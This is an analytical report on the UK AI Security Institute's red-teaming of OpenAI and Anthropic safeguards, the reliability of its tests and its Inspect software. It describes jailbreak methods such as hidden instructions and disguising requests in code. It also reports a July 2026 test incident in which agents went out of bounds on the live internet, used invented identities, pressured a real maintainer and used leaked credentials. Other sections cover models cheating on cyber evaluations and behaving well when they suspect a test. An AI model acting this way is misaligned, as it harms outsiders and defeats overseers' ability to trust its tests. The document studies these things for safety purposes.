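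OpenAI gave the testers helpful-only models, the safety monitor's reasoning, its internal rules on biological misuse and unreleased prototypes of its safeguards. It switched off some defences so that they could examine others separately, and exempted their accounts from bans.

The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering fixes in the product, others to corrections in how OpenAI enforced its policies or to further training for the classifiers. For example, the institute found settings in the complete product that let harmful content through without alerting the moderation system, and OpenAI corrected them. OpenAI also kept a set of the institute's universal jailbreaks and used them to test its monitoring as it made improvements.

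OpenAI does not say in its account how many reports led to a fix, or which fixes it made before a launch and which after. ChatGPT Agent was released while the work was still going on, so its users probably got some fixes late.

According to OpenAI, the institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. The institute's conclusion is better evidence than a list of fixes, because the same testers had attacked the system from the beginning and could compare. But the institute published no measurements to support its conclusion.

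Some of the faults were probably not very dangerous. The testers knew how the safeguards worked and could not lose their accounts. OpenAI noted that a malicious user without those advantages would have found certain failures much harder to reach.

The fastest fix that summer came after testers at the American institute, CAISI, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer session the agent was using. Their demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI had used early access to learn how the product was built, but it red-teamed the released version.

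### Anthropic's redesign

Anthropic's work with the two governments began with consultations and grew into continuous testing. It focused on Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. Before release, both institutes had access to models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, at least for work on safeguards, and tested several versions of the classifiers on them.

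Anthropic gave the testers versions of its models with protection ranging from none to complete, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each further layer of defence. It also gave them a description of how the safeguards fitted together, a list of known weaknesses, and the classifier scores for each attempt, so they could see whether an attack was getting closer to success. In the busiest periods, the two sides were in contact every day.

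Anthropic reported in a post that the testers had tricked early classifiers with hidden instructions, and that it had patched the fault. The testers also disguised harmful requests in code, which led to better detection, and hid harmful material inside harmless text, which led to changes in the filters. They also built a system that improves attacks automatically, which had recently turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its defences when it published the post.

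The remaining finding, a universal jailbreak that the safeguards could not detect, had the largest effect. Anthropic wrote that it "prompted us to fundamentally restructure our safeguard architecture" instead of blocking the one attack. Unlike a patch, a redesign can stop similar attacks that nobody has tried yet. It also takes more work, so Anthropic must have considered the problem serious.

Anthropic's testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment, but in its post Anthropic does not say when each was found. It credits most of them to "government red-teamers" without saying which government. NIST, the parent body of CAISI, described the improvements at Anthropic and OpenAI as the result of CAISI's research, "completed in partnership with" the British institute. We can't separate the two institutes' contributions at Anthropic using public evidence. The clearest case of British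 influence is OpenAI's work on biological misuse, because OpenAI described it as a collaboration with the British institute.

Both companies concluded that long collaborations find more than single tests, and OpenAI compared them with "one-off pre-deployment evaluations". The best-documented fixes came from months of contact, which gave the developers time to act on each result.

### The fix that nobody could check

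The GPT-5.5 test shows the risk of repairing safeguards late. The institute's testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that bypassed the model's safeguards against hacking. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over many steps.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave the institute to check had a configuration fault, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI launched the model anyway. Its safety advisory group had received an internal version of the safeguards report and decided that the safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently. Whether the institute's jailbreak still worked at launch is not public.

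OpenAI says in the same system card that the safeguards in the final launch configuration blocked every serious hacking jailbreak that the other outside testers had found and OpenAI had verified. The card makes no such statement about the institute's jailbreak.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing this. It could have written only that the institute had tested the safeguards and that OpenAI had then improved them, and most readers would have assumed that the improvements had worked.

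### How can safeguards improve if testers always break them?

The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it has tested, but the time needed to find one has increased greatly. Its Trends Report compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get the older model to answer harmful questions about biology, by finding and exploiting a publicly known weakness. The newer model took an expert more than seven hours and required a new attack. The attack on the older model worked 98% of the time, and the one on the newer model worked 89% of the time.

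That is an increase of about 40 times, but it comes from comparing only two models, which the institute did not name. They may have come from different companies, so the comparison does not show that any one developer improved. The other comparisons in the Trends Report show that protection was uneven in 2025.

| Comparison | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|
| Two recent models from different companies, same kind of request | 30 minutes | About ten times as long |
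| One model, other harmful requests against biological ones | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| An open-weight model against a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

Companies put most of their effort into biology, and the second comparison suggests that it made a difference. The institute concluded that the amount of work a company puts into its defences matters most. In a public contest that the institute ran with Gray Swan, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack.

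When a jailbreak takes longer to find, fewer people have the skill and patience to develop one, and those who try leave more evidence for the company to notice. The institute also argues that good safeguards on the best models give governments and companies time to prepare. A dangerous ability gets cheaper to reproduce every year and will eventually appear in a model without proper safeguards. That time may be short, given how closely open-weight models now follow closed ones in hacking.

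The times come from experts, and a novice would probably take much longer. They also measure how long it takes to get a forbidden answer, not whether the answer is correct or a beginner could use it. They are therefore better for comparing safeguards than for estimating how likely an attack is.

The institute can take only part of the credit for the improvement. Its Trends Report attributes the improvement to better safety training, extra monitoring and more effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic developed the training and monitoring methods that the report gives as examples. The institute contributed mainly to the search for jailbreaks.

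### What does "dozens of vulnerabilities" count?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026 that the institute had identified dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations, citing the technology department's annual report. In that report, DSIT (2026) credits the institute with testing more than 30 models and securing access agreements with the major developers. Neither the permanent secretary's opening statement nor the passage on the institute's work that year contains a count of vulnerabilities.

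The phrase does appear in an earlier post, *Our 2025 year in review*, by Adam Beaumont, the institute's director at the time. He wrote that red-teaming of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic "revealed dozens of vulnerabilities", including new routes to universal jailbreaks (Beaumont, 2025). If the figure came from this post, it covers one kind of misuse and two companies. It also can't refer only to tests before deployment, because Anthropic's account includes weaknesses that testers found afterwards.

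The figure of dozens counts vulnerabilities found, and the number fixed is not public. Beaumont also did not define a vulnerability, which could be a wrong setting that takes an hour to correct or a jailbreak that forces a redesign. According to the same post, a separate exercise, conducted with Gray Swan, found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. That total presumably counts individual successful attacks, many of them similar, so adding it to the dozens would be misleading.

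Narayan, a minister, made a stronger claim to Parliament in March 2026. He said the institute's tests had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities that developers had addressed before release, according to Parallel Parliament. He named OpenAI and Anthropic but gave no figure or examples. Some fixes did come before a launch, since both companies let the institute attack prototypes, but neither has published enough detail to check whether the number was large.

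### Has a release ever changed?

In their posts of September 2025, neither company described a launch that was delayed or a product that reached fewer customers because of the institute's tests. Both wanted to show that voluntary cooperation worked, so they had reason to mention a major delay. One could still have happened privately, because developers rarely announce release dates far in advance and can postpone a launch without anyone noticing.

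No public evidence connects the institute's results to Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, although the model is the most obvious candidate for a release restricted because of the tests. Anthropic restricted it before the institute published its results.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a weaker example of a developer changing its model because of the tests. OpenAI based its "critical" rating of the model's hacking ability on its own investigation, and then set out the safeguards that such a model needed. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September. On 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. By then the model had been on sale for more than three weeks, and OpenAI is not known to have restricted it in response.

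In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market because of a jailbreak, but the evidence seems to have come from Amazon rather than the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic brought the model back with an updated classifier, which it said blocked the jailbreak in over 99% of cases, according to CybersecAsia. It also opened a scheme for reporting jailbreaks that enable hacking, which anyone can use without signing a confidentiality agreement. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* points out that Anthropic's scheme for jailbreaks involving biological and other weapons is still closed, and argues that outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risks does.

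Anthropic kept Fable 5 on sale after Xander Davies announced the institute's own jailbreak of it. The institute can only try to persuade a developer to wait, and there is no public example of it succeeding.

### Would the companies have fixed the same faults anyway?

Both companies had many other people looking for weaknesses, and OpenAI would still have had plenty to fix without the institute's tests. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of other testing of its biological safeguards, in three campaigns. VentureBeat reported that 16 submissions from ChatGPT Agent's red-teamers exceeded the thresholds for extracting dangerous biological information. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours and warned that the product depended too heavily on monitoring.

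Companies are also automating the work. OpenAI has built GPT-Red, an AI system that attacks its other models. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI has used earlier versions of such systems on its releases since GPT-5.3, and each release has resisted their attacks better than the last. These automated attacks can't explain the fixes of summer 2025, which came before GPT-5.3, but they make it more likely that a developer would now find an ordinary weakness without the institute's help.

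The institute filed more than a dozen reports on a system that OpenAI was also testing heavily by other means. Some may have duplicated what OpenAI already knew, but the company probably would not have kept meeting outside testers every week for three months if they had mostly told it things it knew. OpenAI wrote that outside experts help it "spot issues we might otherwise miss".

Human testers had attacked Anthropic's classifiers for over 3,700 hours with only one complete success. Government testers found several universal jailbreaks, but the comparison is rough because they had access to inside information and some of the versions they attacked were early. Part of their success therefore came from that access. A government team with security clearances is one of the few outsiders a company might trust with such access, which it can't give to thousands of strangers in a public contest.

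The best evidence that the institute found something new comes from February 2026. Its researchers had developed an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks that worked against both Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, and they told the companies before publishing. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had beaten its classifiers under those conditions. OpenAI confirmed much the same about its own classifiers, but only for attacks that did not start from a human's work. Both companies then built specific countermeasures.

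The AI Security Institute had taken months to develop the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with help. The companies probably would not have discovered it soon by themselves. Criminals might not have either, which reduces the immediate benefit of the countermeasures. The institute also warned that better classifiers alone might not stop this kind of attack, and recommended that companies look for suspicious patterns across many requests.

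The companies would probably have found most of the simpler faults eventually, such as the wrong settings in OpenAI's product. Finding them a few months earlier still protects people if no attacker has found them first, but the published accounts don't show how often that happened. The evidence of influence is stronger for Anthropic's redesign and the countermeasures of February 2026, because Anthropic named the discovery that led to the redesign and both companies confirmed that the later attack was new to them.

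## How reliable are the tests?

When a model completes a dangerous task in one of the institute's tests, that is usually good evidence of what it can do, but failure or good behaviour is much weaker evidence that it is safe. Good behaviour has also become harder to interpret, because the newest models often suspect they are being tested. In July 2026, models tried to attack real people during the institute's tests, which showed the institute that the tests themselves could be dangerous.

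### The ordinary limits

According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), completing a task shows that a model can do at least that much, but failing one doesn't prove that it lacks the ability. The testers may have run out of time or money before they could bring it out.

None of the access periods Anthropic has stated was long enough for the institute's most thorough testing, and some faults take longer than any of them to appear. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting its own staff use it more widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, while the company was monitoring that internal use. The think tank still considers testing before release necessary, but wants developers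 to rely mainly on staged releases and on monitoring models in use. Risks also now emerge earlier, during development itself, according to UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), so a test in the week before launch comes too late for those.

The version of a model that UK AISI tests may differ from the one that people use, as happened with Mythos Preview. Scores also depend on how much computing power the testers allow. The institute found in 2026 that raising the usual cap changes the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve and how fast the field seems to be advancing.

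Other limits make models look more capable than they are. The institute's best-known cyber ranges have no defenders, for instance. In July 2026 the institute also reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the hidden string by a shortcut passes without showing the skill being tested, so staff need to read the records of successful runs before they trust a high score.

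### The incident of July 2026

In late July 2026 the institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It tested seven models in 122 runs, of which 43 used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a hidden piece of data, according to OpenAI (2026). Their instructions listed the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits.

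The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also turned off the developers' filters against hacking requests. But nobody had told the agents what they were allowed to do online.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took actions on the live internet that the institute had not authorised. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, 17 by agents using Mythos 5 and two by an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer. Agents also tried to persuade other people, or their AI coding assistants, to run harmful code. Nobody had instructed the agents to deceive anyone. GPT-5.6 Sol used an account credential that another company's agent had left in public,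 and connected a server in its test environment to the open internet.

The maintainer refused the malicious code. Another member of the public grew suspicious and opened the code only in an isolated environment built for dangerous software. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant. None of those people had agreed to take part in a government experiment. The institute worked with GitHub, where most of this happened, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had dealt with. It also contacted other affected parties.

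On the morning of 28 July, about three days after the behaviour began, the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They had no system for watching what the agents did during a run. Such a system could have caught the behaviour sooner. The internet connection was part of the design, so the agents had not broken out of their isolated environment.

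The institute partly blamed the difficulty of the task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond its remit to succeed. But agents also did so in runs where they had everything they needed. The institute accepted that it had judged open internet access safe enough for earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

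These counts are a poor guide to how often a model would behave this way. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic, but most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. That agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them. The runs influenced one another, so they were not 122 independent trials.

### What the institute paused and changed

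The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before restarting them. By 1 October it had made all three, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | On by default in cyber ranges | Tighter controls, and staff must justify any access |
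| Monitoring | General security alerts | Monitoring of each evaluation as it runs |
| Test design | Relied partly on the model staying within its task | Assumes that a capable model may exceed its task, and limits in advance what it could do |

The institute could then resume most of its evaluation work, although it described the changes as only the first phase. It had also begun searching old tests for similar behaviour it might have missed. By early August it had scanned about 40,000 records containing almost four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

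The pause lasted about two months and covered the whole of September, when Anthropic and OpenAI released several important models. Even if Anthropic had supplied Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September, the institute probably could not have run its riskiest cyber tests on it. The institute could still run fully simulated tests, such as the one in which GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders.

### What the October investigation found

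During the July attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Researchers at the institute wanted to know whether this was an honest mistake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the task from just before the attack, with a simulator in place of the internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test.

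With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly, saying that the attack was outside its task and would harm a real person. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

The researchers concluded that Mythos 5 probably engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it carry on with the task. They identified 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. All 15 supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. The explanation is tentative because it relies on the models' own words and the institute did not know how Anthropic had trained the models.

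Tests that consist only of questions and answers can miss harmful behaviour. Mythos 5 could identify a harmful action when asked and then take it in the middle of a long task, so an evaluator who had only asked would have been falsely reassured.

The researchers tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the behaviour was more common. They gave each model a hacking challenge with a permitted target and recorded how often it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead.

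| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
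| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's result is less reassuring. GPT-5.5 did not attack mostly because the attack looked too difficult, so it might attack if the task were easier or the model more capable.

The figure for GPT-6 Astra may be too high. In 89% of its runs, the model correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might have behaved differently towards a real target. But Mythos 5 had also claimed that its targets were simulated, when they were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

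### Why did newer Claude models behave better?

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, and Anthropic and the institute published separate investigations on 23 October. On the institute's side, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that they could not tell how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from the models recognising the test. That is more cautious than the position described in XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), which reported a disagreement in which Anthropic credits better training and the institute suspects that the newer models recognised the test.

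*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters here because a model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave well for that reason alone. In the institute's scenarios, Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2% of runs. When researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise had been for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time. The newer Claude models mentioned a possible test much more often, and the researchers noticed that models that did so generally then refrained from attacking.

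Some evidence also supports Anthropic's explanation. When its newer models held back, they mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or outside their task, which is what good training should produce. However, a model that suspects it is being tested may also give the reasons its examiners want to hear. In September, Anthropic published an investigation of separate incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. When it recreated those incidents, its newer models did better but still misbehaved at a rate it found concerning.

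Awareness of being tested is unlikely to explain all of the fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, because Mythos 5.1 would have had to recognise nearly every scenario in which it would otherwise have attacked. Anthropic's own audits suggest a lower level of awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined its models' internal activity and found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 35% of audit records for Mythos 5.1. Those audits used different scenarios, so the comparison is rough, but better training probably accounts for at least part of the improvement.

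### What is a clean result worth now?

The problem had grown by the end of the year. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's audits, which looked at whether such awareness affected behaviour, found that it shaped a choice in 43% of records for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5.

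Neither figure shows how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. On the forum LessWrong, cheema complained that Anthropic's system card offered little or no estimate of the size of this effect, or even its direction. The obvious way to measure it is to compare runs in which the model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't, but there are very few of the latter when the model suspects a test 96% of the time.

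If Mythos 5.2 behaved perfectly throughout such a test, the result would not show whether it would behave as well for a customer or does so only when it thinks it is being tested. Bad behaviour is easier to interpret, because a model that attacks despite suspecting a test of its conduct would presumably be no more careful without that suspicion.

Tests are hard to disguise. In April 2026 the institute ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment on its research platform and tried to keep the agent from working out where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

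That same month, the institute had published *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research and found no confirmed case. The institute called this encouraging but warned that a sophisticated model might commit sabotage only when confident of success, and that its method might miss such sabotage. The result makes frequent, careless sabotage unlikely but does little to rule out rare, careful sabotage.

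Researchers know about evaluation awareness mainly because models write out their reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues said that they could not have understood the July incident without this written reasoning, although they could not verify its accuracy. If a future model recognised tests without mentioning it, its results would deserve less trust than those of Mythos 5.2, even though they would look more reliable.

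### Did the incident cost the institute influence?

The incident was embarrassing for a body that publishes guidance on how to contain AI agents. The Record reported that this incident and similar ones disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic had raised questions about whether the industry's containment practices were adequate. But the developers had little reason to treat the institute as uniquely careless. On 30 July, Anthropic had reported three cases in which its models got into real computer systems during tests. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website during a test by Irregular, a private company, because Irregular's environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

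The institute probably protected its reputation by being open about the incident. It published its report a week after discovering the problem and admitted its own errors. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its first statement, called for a broader conversation about testing capable agents safely and said it looked forward to working with the institute on the incident.

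Anthropic took the findings seriously. It cited the incident when it raised its own risk rating in August 2026, and at the end of that month it promised an in-depth analysis in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that the company published the analysis in October and accepted that the behaviour was severe. A few researchers from each side could read the complete records, and the institute agreed to share them with METR for an independent review.

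Anthropic would probably have found the underlying fault without the institute. It had already had its own incident, in which Mythos 5 misbehaved during a similar hacking challenge, and its investigation reached similar conclusions. The institute's more distinctive contribution was to compare both companies' models in the same scenarios, with their complete written reasoning and without their cyber filters. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would normally have that access to the other's models.

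The incident could still make developers more cautious about what they allow. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it assesses testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and when a test must stop. The institute had not visibly lost access by October. Its investigation covered eight models with their cyber filters off, including Mythos 5.1, which it had not been able to test before release. But those experiments were entirely simulated, and new conditions would mainly affect tests on the live internet, which are the most realistic and, as the institute found in July, the most dangerous to other people.

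## Who uses the institute's open-source testing software?

The US government's AI testers and two leading private evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, use Inspect, the institute's free software, to run tests. Frontier developers reportedly use it too, but the evidence is much weaker. The institute needs no company's permission to publish software, and people could keep using Inspect even if the institute lost all access to unreleased models. But the institute has no say in what others test with it or what they do about the results.

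JJ Allaire, who founded the data-analysis software company RStudio, developed Inspect during a sabbatical at the institute. When the institute released it in May 2024, Ian Hogarth wrote in UK AISI's progress report that open-source software could help governments, companies and universities coordinate. By mid-2025 the institute was using Inspect for nearly all its automated tests, according to Husain's (2025) annotated version of a talk by Allaire, *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*.

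### From a question to a score

Every Inspect test combines a dataset of questions or tasks, a solver that gets an answer from the model, and a scorer that marks it. An early edition of the documentation, UK AISI's *Inspect*, uses questions based on the Sally-Anne test, which measures whether someone can work out what another person falsely believes.

1. The dataset supplies a question and the correct answer. Hannah and Noah enter a patio, where a sweater is in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. Where will Hannah look for it? The correct answer is "pantry".
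2. The solver tells the model to reason step by step, collects its answer, then asks it to criticise and improve that answer.
3. The scorer sends the final answer and the word "pantry" to a model that acts as the marker, because the answer may be several sentences long. The marker decides whether the two agree.
4. The software does the same for every other question, calculates the share of correct answers and saves a log.

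The log contains the model's name, the steps in the solver, every question with its answer and mark, the number of tokens used and any errors. If the marker wrongly rejected a correct answer, anyone with the log can find the mistake.

Tests of agents have the same parts. In a capture-the-flag task, the solver is the loop that runs the model's commands, and the scorer checks whether the submitted answer contains the hidden string. One example in the current documentation for UK AISI's *Inspect* allows the model three submissions and 30 messages.

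Inspect saves testers from building their own testing software. It connects to more than 20 model providers, so a tester can run the same test on another company's model by changing one name in a command. But the tester still makes choices that affect the score. In the documentation's example of a test marked by a model, the model being tested marks its own answers unless the tester names another marker. Two testers using the same questions might get different scores if they choose different markers, or if one leaves out the step in which the model criticises its own answer.

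### Ready-made tests, isolation and the Playbook

In November 2024 the institute launched Inspect Evals, a shared library of tests, with the AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* described dozens of tests in subjects such as coding, mathematics and cybersecurity. The library had more than 70 tests by July 2025, when *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) described the maintainers' first eight months of work. It had more than 200 by June 2026.

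The entry for UK AISI's *CyberSecEval 4*, a group of public cybersecurity tests, shows how the library helps people repeat a result. It specifies the exact copy of the data, so that everyone gets the same questions, and gives results for five models on 183 items each. The entry also shows that these results come from version 1-A of the test, while the current version is 2-B. The two versions differ only in how the software shuffles the questions.

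Testing an agent means running commands that nobody has checked. In August 2025 the institute released a toolkit for running them away from the computer that controls the test, and the institute's extensions now support container clusters, rented Amazon machines and virtual machines. Inspect can still run the commands directly on the tester's computer, but Allaire warned that testers should use this option only when the whole test is already inside another isolated environment.

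SandboxEscapeBench, from March 2026, tests whether an agent can break out of its container. According to UK AISI's *Blog*, a later tool called optstop saves testers money by ending a test once the estimate is precise enough, and another, Transect, helps them follow what an agent did during a long run.

The Engineering Playbook of 18 June 2026 describes the rest of the institute's testing platform and links to its published code. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* divides the platform into five layers.

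| Layer | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Evaluate | Writing tests that others can repeat |
| Isolate | Containing agents, more strictly for riskier work |
| Connect | Auditing requests to model providers and controlling their cost |
| Run | The researcher's machine, data and computing power |
| Scale | Hosting the largest open-weight models |

An organisation can adopt one layer or copy the whole design. The Playbook came out about five weeks before the July 2026 incident, so anyone who copied the June design may also need the security changes the institute made afterwards.

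### Who builds on it?

METR has committed most heavily to Inspect. It built its own framework, Vivaria, in 2023, but METR's *Vivaria* now recommends Inspect for new projects. In January 2026, after moving its tests to Inspect, METR (2026) published revised estimates of AI models' time horizons, its best-known results. It also contributes code to Inspect and has built a cloud platform, described in METR's *Hawk*, for running large numbers of Inspect tests.

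Apollo Research switched to Inspect in November 2024 after a three-month trial. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* acknowledges that Apollo would lose control over design decisions and that converting its old tests might take weeks. But Apollo expected Inspect to gain features that would take Apollo months to build, and it had found converting its tests for partners who used other software "quite painful". The Inspect team also impressed Apollo by adding many features the morning after Apollo asked for them.

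The United States is the best-documented government user outside Britain. CAISI (2026) used Inspect's built-in agent to test the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. In a funding appeal by Arcadia Impact (2025), a member of the British institute's staff says CAISI also based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, on the shared library's code. UK AISI says other government bodies have adopted Inspect and the isolation toolkit, but does not name them.

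There is less evidence about universities. A member of a Harvard student group has contributed to the library. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect itself, but that total does not show where they work or how much each of them contributed.

Husain lists Anthropic, DeepMind and "Grok" (presumably its maker, xAI) among the adopters. He was introducing a talk by the software's creator and did not say which teams use Inspect or for what, so he might be counting a research group that ran a few experiments. A system card describing release tests run on Inspect would be much better evidence, but no system card seems to confirm his claim. The library does include DeepMind's tests for dangerous capabilities, but that shows only that outsiders can run them in Inspect.

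The institute has also adopted a developer's software. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to test another in simulated scenarios and a third to score the tested model's behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the institute made Petri a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that Allaire founded and that now develops Inspect with the institute. Anthropic wanted Petri to be independent of any AI company so that others would trust its results.

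Download counts are a poor guide to how many people use Inspect. Automated systems may download a package again each time they run, and frequent updates raise the total further. Inspect reached version 0.3.224 on 20 May 2026, according to UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026). Four months later, UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) required Inspect 0.3.261 or newer.

### Does shared software make tests comparable?

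When METR changed frameworks, it ran the same tasks on five models in both the old and the new one. The table shows METR's estimates of the models' time horizons at a 50% success rate.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
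| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

Only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different task scores, and both did better in Vivaria. METR suspected that these two models were sensitive to the prompts and other details of the agent software. When it ran three of the models on a newer set of tasks, the two frameworks gave almost identical estimates. The framework therefore probably matters less than how the tester sets up the agent inside it.

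Two testers who both use Inspect can get different scores if they set up their tests differently. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software tasks, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and token budgets. For hacking challenges, it gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a budget of one million "weighted" tokens, whereas the British institute's usual limit is 2.5 million tokens. The two governments also use different challenges, so their hacking scores aren't directly comparable.

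In July 2026, the institute and its foreign counterparts agreed guidance on AI evaluation. It covers both the settings evaluators use to generate answers and the criteria they use to score them, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Inspect's logs make differences in these settings and criteria easier to find if the tester releases the logs. Testers have good reason to withhold logs from tests involving biological weapons or new jailbreaks.

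### What are the alternatives?

When METR compared Vivaria with Inspect in August 2024, Vivaria had some features that Inspect lacked, such as letting users return to an earlier point in an agent's run, change something and continue from there. But Vivaria's users had to share a central server, while Inspect saved its logs as files that a tester could send to anyone (METR's *Comparison with Inspect* (2024)). Inspect was also better suited to simple question-and-answer tests. METR is now winding down work on new features for Vivaria.

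Harbor is a more active alternative to Inspect and has well-known tests of coding agents, such as Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. Testers can use both, because an add-on runs Harbor's tasks inside Inspect. Some of Harbor's tasks are already in UK AISI's *Evals*, the official list of ready-made tests.

### How much influence does free software bring?

METR and Apollo had working frameworks before Inspect and would have kept testing models without it. Inspect saved them time and made it easier to share tests. A new government institute or a small research group probably gains more, because it would otherwise have to build everything itself, but such users have published less about their experience.

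Inspect can help someone find a dangerous ability, but it does not define how much danger is acceptable. A developer could use it every day and still reject the institute's view of whether a model is ready for release. Inspect also cannot replace access to a model. In September 2026, the institute could not use it to test Mythos 5.1 because it did not have the model.

Inspect's open-source licence lets anyone copy and change the code, so the software would outlast a change in UK or US policy. The institute has also given up some control, since it shares development with Meridian Labs and others can make their own versions.

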